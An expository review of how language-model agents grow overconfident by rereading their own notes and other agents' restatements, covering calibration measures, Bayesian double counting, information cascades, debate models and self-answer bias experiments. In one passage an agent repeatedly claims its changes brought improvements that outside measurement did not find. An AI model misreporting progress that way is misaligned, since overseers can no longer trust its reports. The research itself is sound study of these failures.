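# Confidence spirals in language-model agents that read their own and each other's outputs

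## How an agent comes to read its own claims, and how its confidence is measured

A confidence spiral is a repeated rise in an AI agent's confidence in a claim, caused by rereading text that nobody has checked. The agent reads the claim, becomes more confident in it and restates it more firmly. Later it reads its restatement, or what other agents wrote in response, and becomes more confident again. This could affect agents that keep notes, summarize their own work and share message boards, because language models wrote some of the text they read. Researchers have found the effect in some experimental designs but not in others. Interpreting those results requires knowing how an agent comes to reread its own words and what researchers measure when they describe an agent as "more confident".

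### What an agent has in front of it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Apart from what it learned in training, the model works only from its context. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines context in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as the set of tokens the model receives when it produces output. The context holds the user's request, the developer's instructions, any documents, and what the model has written so far. Anthropic defines an agent as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

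The model also uses tools through text. It writes a short structured request, for instance to search the web or open a file. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the longer context and writes its next request. Markers usually show which passages came from a tool and which from the model, but they don't normally show whether anyone has checked what a passage asserts.

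Contexts have a limited size, so developers have agents keep notes. *Memory tool*, in Anthropic's Claude Platform Docs, describes a directory of files that the model can create, read and edit, and that outlasts the session. The system automatically adds an instruction to check that directory before doing anything else, with a warning that the context may be lost at any moment, so the agent starts each session by reading its own notes. Another technique is compaction, in which a model summarizes a conversation that is nearing the size limit and a new context begins from the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool outputs. A lead agent can also hand work to sub-agents, each of which may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand.

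These techniques save room by keeping conclusions and dropping much of the material behind them. This is sensible, since a raw search result from two hours ago is mostly clutter, but it can also remove the doubt attached to a conclusion. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may store something it held with low confidence and later retrieve it with no record that the confidence was low. For example, a note that reads "supplier may be late, one unconfirmed post" can become "supplier late" after two rounds of summarizing.

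### Two routes back

In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate an agent's internal environment (memory files, tool logs, stored summaries) from its external one (retrieved documents, web pages, messages from other agents). An unchecked claim can return to the agent through either. In the internal environment, the agent saves a guess and reads it back, and what began as an error or an assumption can "later reappear as apparent corroboration".

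In the external route, an agent posts a guess, other agents restate it, and the first agent reads the restatements. The repetition is harder to notice because the names and wording have changed. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the general structure, in which each agent's context grows recursively from its neighbours' outputs. The same thing can happen more slowly on the web. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that language models write all or part of a growing number of online news articles, often by rewriting existing ones.

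Suppose an agent has to judge whether a company will miss a delivery date, and it finds four posts about the delivery on a shared message board. Another agent wrote the first post after seeing a remark about a parts shortage in a trade newsletter and inferring that the delivery would probably be late. Three more agents read that post and wrote their own. One restated it and added a paragraph on how shortages usually develop, another listed the delay among "known risks", and the last wrote that several reports now predicted a late delivery. The judging agent sees four authors stating the same conclusion in different words. It saves a note to itself that multiple sources expect a delay, and it may post that to the board too. The next morning it reads its own note and a board that may now have five posts.

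Everything on the board about the delay goes back to one remark and one inference, though nobody has lied and the conclusion may be right. The extra paragraph in the second post adds little evidence because, as *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) observes, different explanations can rest on the same unverified connection. Summaries also tend to leave the agreement more visible than the common source. In practice, posts often depend only partly on a common source. If the third author had also looked up the supplier's shipping records, that post would have added some independent evidence, and the judging agent would have been right to give it weight.

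Looking up the records would have been verification, which means checking a claim against something not derived from it, such as a source document, a measurement or a program run. Opening a second website does not verify the claim if that website copied from the board. The *Memory tool* manual applies this principle to software, advising that an agent mark a feature complete only after an end-to-end test confirms that it works. Agents' own reports can be a poor substitute for such checks. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent asserted in each of 54 work cycles that its change would bring an improvement, but outside measurement found none in 56% of them.

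### Four ways to measure confidence

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to a claim or an answer. Researchers have no single way to measure it, and different measures can disagree.

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model gives its answer along with a percentage, or uses words such as "probably" that the researcher converts to a number. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) lists refinements such as asking for the two most likely answers with a number for each, or asking many times and averaging. Stated numbers tend to be high and round. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of three to nine billion parameters (small by current standards), when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence at rates above 90%, whether or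 not they are correct. This makes spirals harder to study, because a number that starts at the maximum cannot rise.

An agent's stated confidence can also rise without the agent becoming surer. The model may be trying to please whoever it is talking to, or the number may drift upward from one reply to the next. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) checks for this by asking the same questions about a related belief and an unrelated one. If the judging agent really has become surer of a late delivery, it should also become surer that customers will complain, but its view of next week's weather should not change.

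Token probability avoids asking. On a multiple-choice question the researcher reads off the probability that the model gave to the answer's letter. For a longer answer $r$ of $|r|$ tokens, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, use the length-normalized likelihood

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{w \in r}\log p(w \mid \text{preceding text})\right),$$

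which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a confidence of about 0.71. What this captures is how predictable the wording was. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same and can score differently, and *CLSGen* (2026) adds that the result depends on how the system cuts words into tokens and does not reflect the full reasoning process. Rereading makes matters worse, because a sentence that already stands in the context is easy to copy, so its tokens can become more probable for reasons that have nothing to do with its truth. Many commercial models do not expose these probabilities at all.

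A variant called P(True) avoids the wording problem. The researcher shows the model its proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and records the probability the model assigns to "true". But this makes the model read its own claim once more, which is the behavior under study.

Agreement among repeated samples measures confidence using only the model's outputs. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and takes the share of runs that give the same answer. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses ten runs per question, so the score moves in steps of ten percentage points. A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%. All ten runs also start from the same context. If that context contains the four posts about the delivery, the model reads the same posts in every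 run, and agreement among the runs adds no evidence beyond the newsletter's remark.

The remaining option is to have a second model rate the first one's output. A study needs to specify whether the rater scores how sure the text sounds or how likely it finds the claim, because a hesitant sentence about an obvious fact would score low on the first and high on the second. If the rater sees only the agent's transcript, it depends on the same unverified statements as the agent. Access to the original material may not be enough either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, the rate of rumour acceptance stayed above 50% with a judge that had such access.

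### Calibration

High confidence is no fault in itself. What matters is whether it fits the facts, and the term for that fit is calibration: of all the claims a model holds at 80%, about 80% should be true. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts $N$ answers into $K$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number $n_k$ of answers in it:

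$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_k - \mathrm{conf}_k\bigr|.$$

Suppose an agent judges ten deliveries. It is 60% confident in five of its judgments, and three of those are correct. It is 80% confident in the other five, and four of those are correct. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The agent then rereads its notes and, without changing any answers, raises its confidence to 80% in the first five and 95% in the other five.

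| Judgments | Correct | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 (60%) | 60% | 80% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 4 (80%) | 80% | 95% | 0.15 |

The ECE is now 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.175, although the agent is right exactly as often as before.

The measure has some weaknesses that matter for studying spirals. It uses absolute gaps, so an agent that is underconfident by the same amounts also scores 0.175. Showing overconfidence therefore also requires the signed difference between average confidence and accuracy. The choice of bins affects the result too, and Lin and colleagues warn that it can change which of two methods looks better. They also note that a forecaster who always gives the overall success rate, 70% in the example, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which claims to trust.

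An agent that is too cautious at its first reading and too sure at its fifth can look well calibrated if the researcher pools all the readings. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore compute the calibration error separately at each turn of a conversation, which they call ECE@T. Lin and colleagues likewise define calibration at each checkpoint of an agent's run.

### What counts as a spiral

Studies of agents often do not distinguish three changes that can occur separately: an agent may become more confident, be wrong more often, or stop changing its answer. *Rehearse* (2026) uses the term "confidence cliff" for both a rise in commitment and a fall in accuracy, describing a loop whose judgment of what to try next becomes "more committal and less reliable" as it accumulates successes. The "Spiral of Hallucination" in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) is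 closer to the second change alone. An agent writes an error into its history and, at the next step, treats it as part of the ground truth. This could happen while the agent's stated confidence stayed flat or dropped.

Refusing to change an answer is also different from being confident in it. Researchers test for refusal by presenting contrary evidence and counting how often the answer changes. An agent may keep its answer because it is overconfident, but also because it has good grounds or because its instructions reward consistency. An agent can also become more confident while changing its answer. When Zhang, Li and colleagues tried to talk a small model out of its answers, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose.

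A pattern counts as a confidence spiral if confidence rises over repeated readings, no new evidence arrives in the meantime, and accuracy does not rise along with confidence.

Checking the middle condition requires care because a longer conversation usually contains more information as well as more text. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a good way to separate the two. The researchers had language models guess a hidden object or city from a series of hints, and at a given turn they replaced the real hint with an empty exchange (the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes"). Any rise in confidence after that exchange cannot come from information about the answer. The results also depend heavily on the measure used. For one model in the city game, P(True) rose by about 15 points after the empty exchange, while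 a measure of whether the clues were sufficient to determine the answer fell by about 12.

The accuracy condition is there because rereading can be useful. A model that rereads its notes may catch a mistake or draw an inference it had missed, and if it is then right more often, its extra confidence is justified even without new evidence. If accuracy rises a little and confidence rises a lot, only the excess confidence needs explaining. Accuracy has to be measured over many judgments, so even if the company does deliver late, that one outcome cannot show whether the agent was justified in being certain after reading four versions of the same remark.

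The word "repeated" in the first condition distinguishes a spiral from a single jump in confidence that then levels off. Such a jump is overconfidence and may do harm, but in a spiral the more confident agent writes more confident text, which is then fed back as input. An experiment that shows a model one fixed passage once can therefore test only one step of the loop.

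## Why repeated claims can pass for new evidence: the theory

Rereading a claim should change an agent's confidence only if the new reading carries information that the earlier one lacked. Probability theory makes this exact. The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a confidence of 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. When a report comes in, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

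$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{claim false})}.$$

### One remark counted four times

Suppose the judging agent in the delivery example starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and that the newsletter's remark about a parts shortage was three times as likely to appear if the delivery was going to be late. The first post on the board relays the conclusion the remark supports, so reading it justifies odds of 3 to 1, or 75% confidence. The other three authors had read only that post and would have written much the same thing whether or not a delay was coming. Each of their posts therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the agent should stay at 75%.

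If the agent instead double counts, treating each repeat as a separate source as reliable as the newsletter, it triples the odds each time, to 9, 27 and then 81 to 1. Its confidence rises to 90%, 96.4% and then 98.8%. Counting its own note the next morning as a fifth report would raise its confidence to 99.6%. Deliveries with this much evidence of a delay would still be late only about 75% of the time, so an agent at 98.8% is overconfident by almost 24 percentage points.

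Usually the agent can't tell whether a post is a pure copy. Say there is an 80% chance that the second author copied the first post, and a 20% chance that the author consulted an independent source that is right 75% of the time. The second post would then agree with the first in 95% of cases if the delivery will be late and in 85% if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so the agent should raise its confidence that the delivery will be late from 75% to 77%. If the second post disagreed, it would keep its full weight and return the agent to 50%, because only an author who had consulted an independent source would disagree.

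### When the rise runs away and when it settles

An agent might discount repeats without ignoring them. Let it give the first report a weight of 1 and later reports weights $w_2, w_3$ and so on, where a weight of one half means multiplying the odds by $\sqrt{3}$ instead of 3. Starting from even odds, after $n$ reports it has

$$\text{odds} = 3^{\,1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}.$$

Whether confidence keeps rising towards certainty depends on whether the sum of the weights has a limit. If the weight is constant, the sum has no limit, so confidence approaches certainty however small the weight is. At a weight of one tenth per repeat, the agent passes 99% after 32 repeats. If the weights halve each time (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...), their sum approaches 2 and the odds approach 9 to 1, which is 90% confidence.

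| Reports read | Correct | Every report in full | One tenth per repeat | Weights halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 77.0% | 83.9% |
| 3 | 75% | 96.4% | 78.9% | 87.2% |
| 4 | 75% | 98.8% | 80.7% | 88.7% |
| Without end | 75% | towards 100% | towards 100% | towards 90% |

A short experiment could easily give the wrong impression of which discounting agent is in more danger. After four reports, the agent with halving weights is the more overconfident of the two, but the other agent's confidence has no ceiling short of certainty. Confidence can grow this way even when each repeat counts for less than the one before. For example, weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up without limit, and an agent using them passes 99% confidence at the 37th report.

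In all these cases the repeated text stays the same, but in a full spiral the agent also rewrites the claim to match its new confidence. An agent might state 75%, read its statement back as independent evidence favoring the claim 3 to 1, and arrive at 90%. It then states 90%, reads that back as independent evidence of 9 to 1, and arrives at 98.8%. One more round gives odds of 6,561 to 1. Few real agents would be this naive, but the example shows why feeding restatements back can raise confidence much faster than rereading a fixed note.

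### Why a predictable rise is a sign of error

A reasoner who counts evidence correctly cannot predict which way its own confidence will move. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, write this martingale property as

$$E[\Delta b \mid b_{\text{prior}} = p] = 0 \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the present belief and $\Delta b$ the coming change in it. Suppose the judging agent, at 75%, is about to open the supplier's shipping records, which point the right way 80% of the time. It should expect a 65% chance that the records indicate a delay, which would take it to 92%, and a 35% chance that they indicate the opposite, which would take it to 43%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 75%, where the agent already stands.

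If the agent could predict that its next reading would, on average, raise its confidence to 90%, it would already have reason to be 90% confident now. An agent that double counts breaks the rule, because anyone who knows that the board is full of restatements can predict that the agent's confidence will rise from 75% to 90% and beyond. The agent with halving weights also breaks the rule, even though its confidence levels off.

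A single rise in confidence proves nothing, since good evidence often confirms what a reasoner already believed. He and his colleagues therefore look for predictable movement across many questions, using a statistic described in the next section. A predictable rise can also come from a mistake in the first estimate. A model that reports 60% confidence in answers it gets right 80% of the time started too low, and will tend to become more confident when it reads sound evidence. Finding no predictable movement is only weak reassurance, because an agent that ignores all evidence shows none, and neither does one whose confidence changes at random.

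### Information cascades

Copying can mislead a group even when everybody in it reasons correctly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, imagine a queue of people who each decide whether to adopt or reject something, such as a new product, that is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability $p$, and sees what earlier people decided but not their signals. Anyone who finds the options equally attractive tosses a coin. With signals that are 70% accurate, the queue can develop like this:

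1. The first person has a favourable signal and adopts. Everyone behind can infer what the signal was.
2. The second person adopts if the next signal is favourable too. An unfavourable signal exactly cancels the first one, and the second person tosses a coin.
3. After two adoptions, the third person knows that the first signal was favourable and that the second probably was. Together the adoptions justify a confidence of 75.3%. An unfavourable signal of the third person's own would lower this only to 57%, so the third person adopts whatever the signal.
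4. The fourth person realizes that the third would have adopted in any case and so learns nothing from that decision. The fourth person is in the same position as the third, adopts as well, and so does everyone after.

The queue is now in an information cascade, in which people follow earlier decisions and ignore their own evidence. Two early rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way. If the first two people disagree, their decisions cancel and the third starts afresh, but 79% of queues are in a cascade after two people and nearly all of them after ten. The chance that the cascade is wrong is

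$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)},$$

which for $p = 0.7$ comes to 24.7%. A person who ignored the queue would be wrong 30% of the time, so a thousand predecessors reduce the error by only about five points. If people could see one another's signals, latecomers would almost never be wrong.

Rational followers do not grow more confident as the cascade lengthens. The public evidence justifies 75.3% confidence after two adoptions and the same after a million. Cascades are right 75.3% of the time, so the followers are perfectly calibrated. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that a cascade is fragile because it rests on so little information. One public announcement, even one less accurate than a single person's signal, can be enough to make people consult their own evidence again.

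Followers become overconfident only if they also double-count the evidence. A follower who treats ten adoptions as ten independent signals reaches odds of about 4,800 to 1, or 99.98% confidence. One contrary announcement as accurate as a private signal would then lower that confidence only to 99.95%. A late check of the facts should therefore easily change the minds of agents in a cascade on a message board, unless they have also mistaken the length of the thread for evidence.

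Whether a cascade forms depends on how much each decision reveals. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), explains that rational people whose actions reveal their exact beliefs eventually pool everything they know. Agents that posted probabilities instead of verdicts could in principle do the same. But passing on a little of the reasoning is not enough. In one extension of the cascade model, each person also sees the private signal of the person immediately ahead, and wrong cascades still form and can last forever.

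### Persuasion bias

The standard treatment of double counting in groups is *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* by DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003). They define persuasion bias as failing to account for possible repetition in the information people receive. In their theory, people exchange opinions over a social network, and a person's influence on the group depends not only on accuracy but also on how well connected that person is.

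Suppose a small network in which agent A exchanges estimates with B and C, but B and C do not exchange estimates with each other. Each agent repeatedly replaces its estimate with the average of its own and those it receives. All three start with equally good information, so each starting estimate should count for a third of the final consensus. But A's estimate reaches B and C and returns to A as part of their answers, and it ends up counting for three sevenths, while B's and C's count for two sevenths each.

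In this network, the consensus cannot be more extreme than the most extreme starting estimate. Four posts that each put the chance of a delay at 75% average to 75%, whereas multiplying their odds gives 98.8%. Whether repetition raises confidence therefore depends on how the reader combines reports. An agent that averages may still become too sure of the average if it treats four copies of one measurement as independent, because four independent measurements of equal quality would halve the margin of error, while copies leave it unchanged.

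Double counting can be hard to avoid entirely. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a case where two people each see only a first person's action, and a fourth sees all three actions. The fourth should give the first person's action *negative* weight to offset the double counting. Suppose everyone states odds, and each of the first three has an independent source worth 3 to 1. The first states 3 to 1, and the other two, having combined that with their own sources, each state 9 to 1. Multiplying the three statements gives 243 to 1. The correct figure is 27 to 1, which the fourth person reaches by multiplying the two nines and dividing by the first person's three. To do this, the fourth person must know who had read whom, which a message board may not show.

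Experiments suggest that people do show this bias. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) found in six experiments that people judge an opinion to be more widespread after hearing one group member repeat it, even when they know that only one person is speaking. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular opinion not always so popular*, one person stating a view three times was on average 90% as effective as three people each stating it once. However, the participants were judging how common an opinion was, not whether it was true. Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), in *Influential listeners*, tested communication over networks and found that influence depended on listening to many others as well as on being heard by many. They treat persuasion bias as the extreme case of a more general rule of imperfect updating.

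Theorists differ on how much a small bias matters. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model by Frick, Iijima and Ishii in which people slightly misjudge how other people's preferences vary. The errors compound with repeated encounters until people approach full confidence in one conclusion, whatever the facts. In a model by Bohren and Hauser, learning fails only when the bias is strong enough. The constant and halving weights in the delivery example produce a similar contrast.

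### Mathematical models of debate

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, suppose that a language model reads the question $x$ and its peers' answers $z_1, \dots, z_n$, infers an underlying concept $\theta$, and answers from that concept. They assume that once the concept is fixed, neither the question nor the other answers have any further influence on the output. The weight that the language model gives to a concept is then proportional to

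$$P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\,\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta).$$

The question enters this formula once, while each peer's answer adds a separate factor, as each post did in the delivery example. Suppose the question alone favours the right concept by 4 to 1, and three peers each give an answer that is three times as likely under a wrong concept as under the right one. The odds become 4 to 27, and the probability the language model assigns to the right concept falls from 80% to 13%. The formula counts all three answers in full even if they stem from the same error in training.

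Estornell and Liu prove that, as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes the most likely concept approaches zero. They also prove that enough similar answers outweigh everything else in the context, including the question. A third result is that expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception, meaning a wrong concept that, to the language model, fits most questions of a given kind better than the right one does. Adding agents is therefore unlikely to help if they learned from similar data, so it matters how much the errors of real models overlap, which a later section covers.

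The first two results describe the limit as the number of agents or similar answers grows indefinitely, and give little indication of how quickly three or five agents would approach that limit. The double counting is also an assumption, since the formula already treats the answers as separate pieces of evidence about the concept.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, reach the more neutral conclusion that debate does not, on average, change how confident agents are. In their theory, an agent keeps a count for each possible answer and chooses an answer with probability equal to its share of the total. After every round, it adds one count for each answer it has seen, including its own. Suppose five identical agents all read one another, and each starts with three counts for "late" and one for "on time", so that the share for "late" is 75%. On average 3.75 of their five answers will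 be "late", so the expected new share is (3 + 3.75)/(4 + 5), which is still 75%.

Belief in the correct answer is therefore a martingale, which means that debate does not change it on average. The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, which holds when identical agents start with the same beliefs and all see every answer. Choi and colleagues compare the process to Pólya's urn, in which one draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The expected share of each colour stays constant, although the actual share in any one urn may drift far from where it started. In their experiments, mostly with language models of seven or eight billion parameters, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat across rounds of debate.

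Agents can grow overconfident even while that average stays flat. In the example, the total count rises from four to 29 over five rounds. At the start, one extra "on time" answer would lower an agent's estimate from 75% to 60%. After five rounds, the same answer would lower an estimate of 75% only to 72.5%. New answers now change the agents' estimates less, although the agents have read only one another's guesses.

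Confidence in whichever answer is ahead can also rise. If the five agents start with one count for each of two answers, they have no information about which is correct. After one round of Choi and colleagues' updating rule, the leading answer has 63% of the counts on average, but it is correct only half the time. The average rises by less with each further round and levels off below 100%. So an agent can satisfy the martingale property for every individual claim and still become overconfident in the answer it would give. Choi and colleagues used accuracy as a proxy for belief, so their flat curves cannot show whether this happened.

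### What theory leaves to experiment

The neutral result no longer holds once correct answers carry more weight than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) extends the urn model by weighting each answer by the confidence of the agent that gave it. Belief in the correct answer then drifts upward if confidence tends to go with correctness, but would drift downward if the most confident agents were more often wrong. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) obtains an upward drift by having each agent privately critique the debate, provided the critiques tend to favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues' result with a theory by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat an immediate majority vote under certain conditions. The theorems do not contradict one another because they start from different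 assumptions.

The martingale theory fits some real models better than others. *When Debate Helps* (2026) ran the same debate procedure with two small language models. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained little over a vote, much as the theory predicts, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained steadily over the rounds. This difference could not have been predicted from the procedure alone, because it depends on how each model uses the answers it reads.

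It is also uncertain whether language models weigh evidence by anything like Bayes' rule. The studies that He and colleagues review have mixed results. In one, models updated roughly as the rule requires after a long series of coin flips, while another rejected the idea that models learn from their context in a Bayesian way. Written answers also contain arguments, which a simple count of answers leaves out. A peer's post might restate a guess, or it might point out an arithmetic error that the reader can check. Theory can't predict how much weight a given language model places on the tenth restatement of a claim, or how that weight changes when the model can see that it wrote the earlier nine.

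## Experiments in which a model sees its own earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested the effect of rereading by asking five language models the same question twice, showing them their first answer in some trials and hiding it in others. The experiment would not work on people, who remember what they answered, but a language model keeps nothing from the first exchange except what the researchers leave in its context.

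### Showing or hiding the answer

Most of the questions had two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The model answered "a" or "b", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter. In the second turn, the model saw the question again, followed by either its own answer or "xx" in its place. The prompt also described advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% (chance) and 100%. This advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or was also replaced by "xx". The researchers made up the adviser, so they could choose its answers and its accuracy. Showing or hiding the first answer, with three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy, gave 36 conditions. The main model in the study, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each condition.

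The model's raw token probabilities were too extreme. Kumaran and colleagues therefore rescaled them to fit its accuracy, about 76%, on 40,000 separate questions.

Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Some of the changes with the answer hidden come from random token sampling rather than reconsideration, because the model sometimes picks a different letter when given the same question again. The comparison is clearest without advice, where the model never changed its answer when the first one was visible.

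Seeing its earlier answer also made the model more confident. In trials without advice, its average confidence in its first choice rose by 0.210 when the answer was visible and changed by no more than 0.001 when it was hidden, although the second prompt gave no evidence about any city's latitude. The model kept every visible answer in these trials, so its accuracy could not have risen with its confidence. In a regression across all kinds of advice, the estimated effect of seeing the answer was also 0.21. Kumaran and colleagues call the effect a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on human decisions.

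A rise of 21 points is large enough to take confidence in an answer from 75% to 96%, about where the agent in the delivery example ends up after it counts two restatements of the newsletter's remark as independent reports.

The researchers also compared each model with an ideal reasoner that starts from the model's own initial confidence and uses Bayes' rule to update on the advice. Positive numbers in the table mean the model was more confident in its first choice than the ideal reasoner would be.

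| Model | No advice, answer hidden | No advice, answer shown | Contrary advice, answer hidden | Contrary advice, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.001 | +0.210 | −0.300 | +0.086 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.079 | +0.144 | −0.338 | +0.007 |
| GPT-4o | −0.154 | +0.136 | −0.312 | −0.250 |

The larger Gemma model and OpenAI's GPT-4o both gained about 14 points of confidence from seeing their own answers. Both also lost confidence when the answer was hidden, perhaps because a transcript that reads "My answer is xx" is odd to continue. For GPT-4o, this loss makes up about half of the gap between the shown and hidden conditions, so the gap overstates how far its confidence rose from its starting level.

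OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, changed its mind in 42.6% of cases when its earlier answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible. OpenAI does not release that model's token probabilities, so its confidence is unknown. The fifth model, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, did not follow the advice at all, and the researchers did not analyse it further.

### Whose answer it is

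A model might keep a visible answer by copying it, without looking at the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues used a task the model always gets right, picking the even number from a pair, and replaced its answer in the transcript with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answers in 74.5% of cases and its own correct answers in 8.8%, so it was still reading the question. But it also kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, even though the task was trivial, so the visible text had some influence of its own.

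Text in the context might also influence the model's answer more than knowledge stored during training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the context held the facts as well as the earlier answer. The bias was about as large as before. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when the earlier answer was visible and in 33.2% when it was hidden.

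The most informative control changed only the attribution, by telling the model that the first answer came from another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The bias disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it could see it and in 31.3% when it couldn't. This result is hard to explain as anchoring on whatever text is present, but it fits the explanation that Kumaran and colleagues favour, in which the model takes its own past choice as a sign that there was good evidence for it.

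Such an inference would make sense for a reasoner who had studied the evidence and then forgotten it. In this experiment, the earlier answer was a single letter drawn from probabilities that the model could recompute from the same question, so it gave the model no new information about the city.

*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, 2025) found that the size of the bias varied greatly with the wording of the prompt and with how much of the earlier context the agent kept. The bias grew when the prompt gave agents the impression that they controlled the choice, and it may be weaker in larger models. The larger Gemma model in the table above also gained less than the smaller one.

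### Contrary advice

The same models that stuck too closely to their answers also overreacted to contradicting advice. When the advice contradicted a hidden answer, Gemma 3 12B switched in 85.0% of cases, and its confidence fell on average by 2.58 times as much as it should under Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 75% confident in an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall 19 points, to about 56%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 27%, so the model would favour the other option.

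Even advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy had this effect, though it is no better than a coin toss and should change nothing. Gemma 3 12B switched more often than not when its confidence in the hidden answer was below about 77%. That threshold rose to 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70%.

When its earlier answer was hidden, the model changed its confidence after agreeing advice by 1.095 times the Bayesian amount, which is close to ideal. Kumaran and colleagues therefore found no confirmation bias, meaning extra weight given to agreeing evidence, in this condition. They could not test for it when the answer was visible, because confidence was already above 90% in most trials and had little room to rise.

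Showing Gemma 3 12B its earlier answer cut its switching under contrary advice from 85.0% to 39.2%. GPT-4o's switching fell only from 87.9% to 83.8%. The two biases can also cancel each other out. Under contrary advice with its answer visible, Gemma 3 27B ended within 0.007 of the ideal reasoner, which would look like good judgment to anyone who tested only that condition.

For an agent on a message board, this means that a post from another agent, whether correct or mistaken, may easily lower the confidence the agent has built on its own words. It also suggests that a single agreeing post need not inflate confidence. The experiment had only one adviser, with a stated accuracy, so it did not test what happens when four posts share a hidden source.

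### The same answer under two labels

The closest thing to a replication on newer models is *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). The researchers gave a model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. They inserted each of the four options, so most of the answers under the model's name were wrong, and the model had not necessarily chosen any of them.

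The experiments covered six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Average confidence was higher for answers under the model's own name on all three measures: by 15.8 percentage points on P(True), 18.1 on a stated percentage, and 26.8 on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed smaller gaps of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The effect also appeared, with varying strength, on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options.

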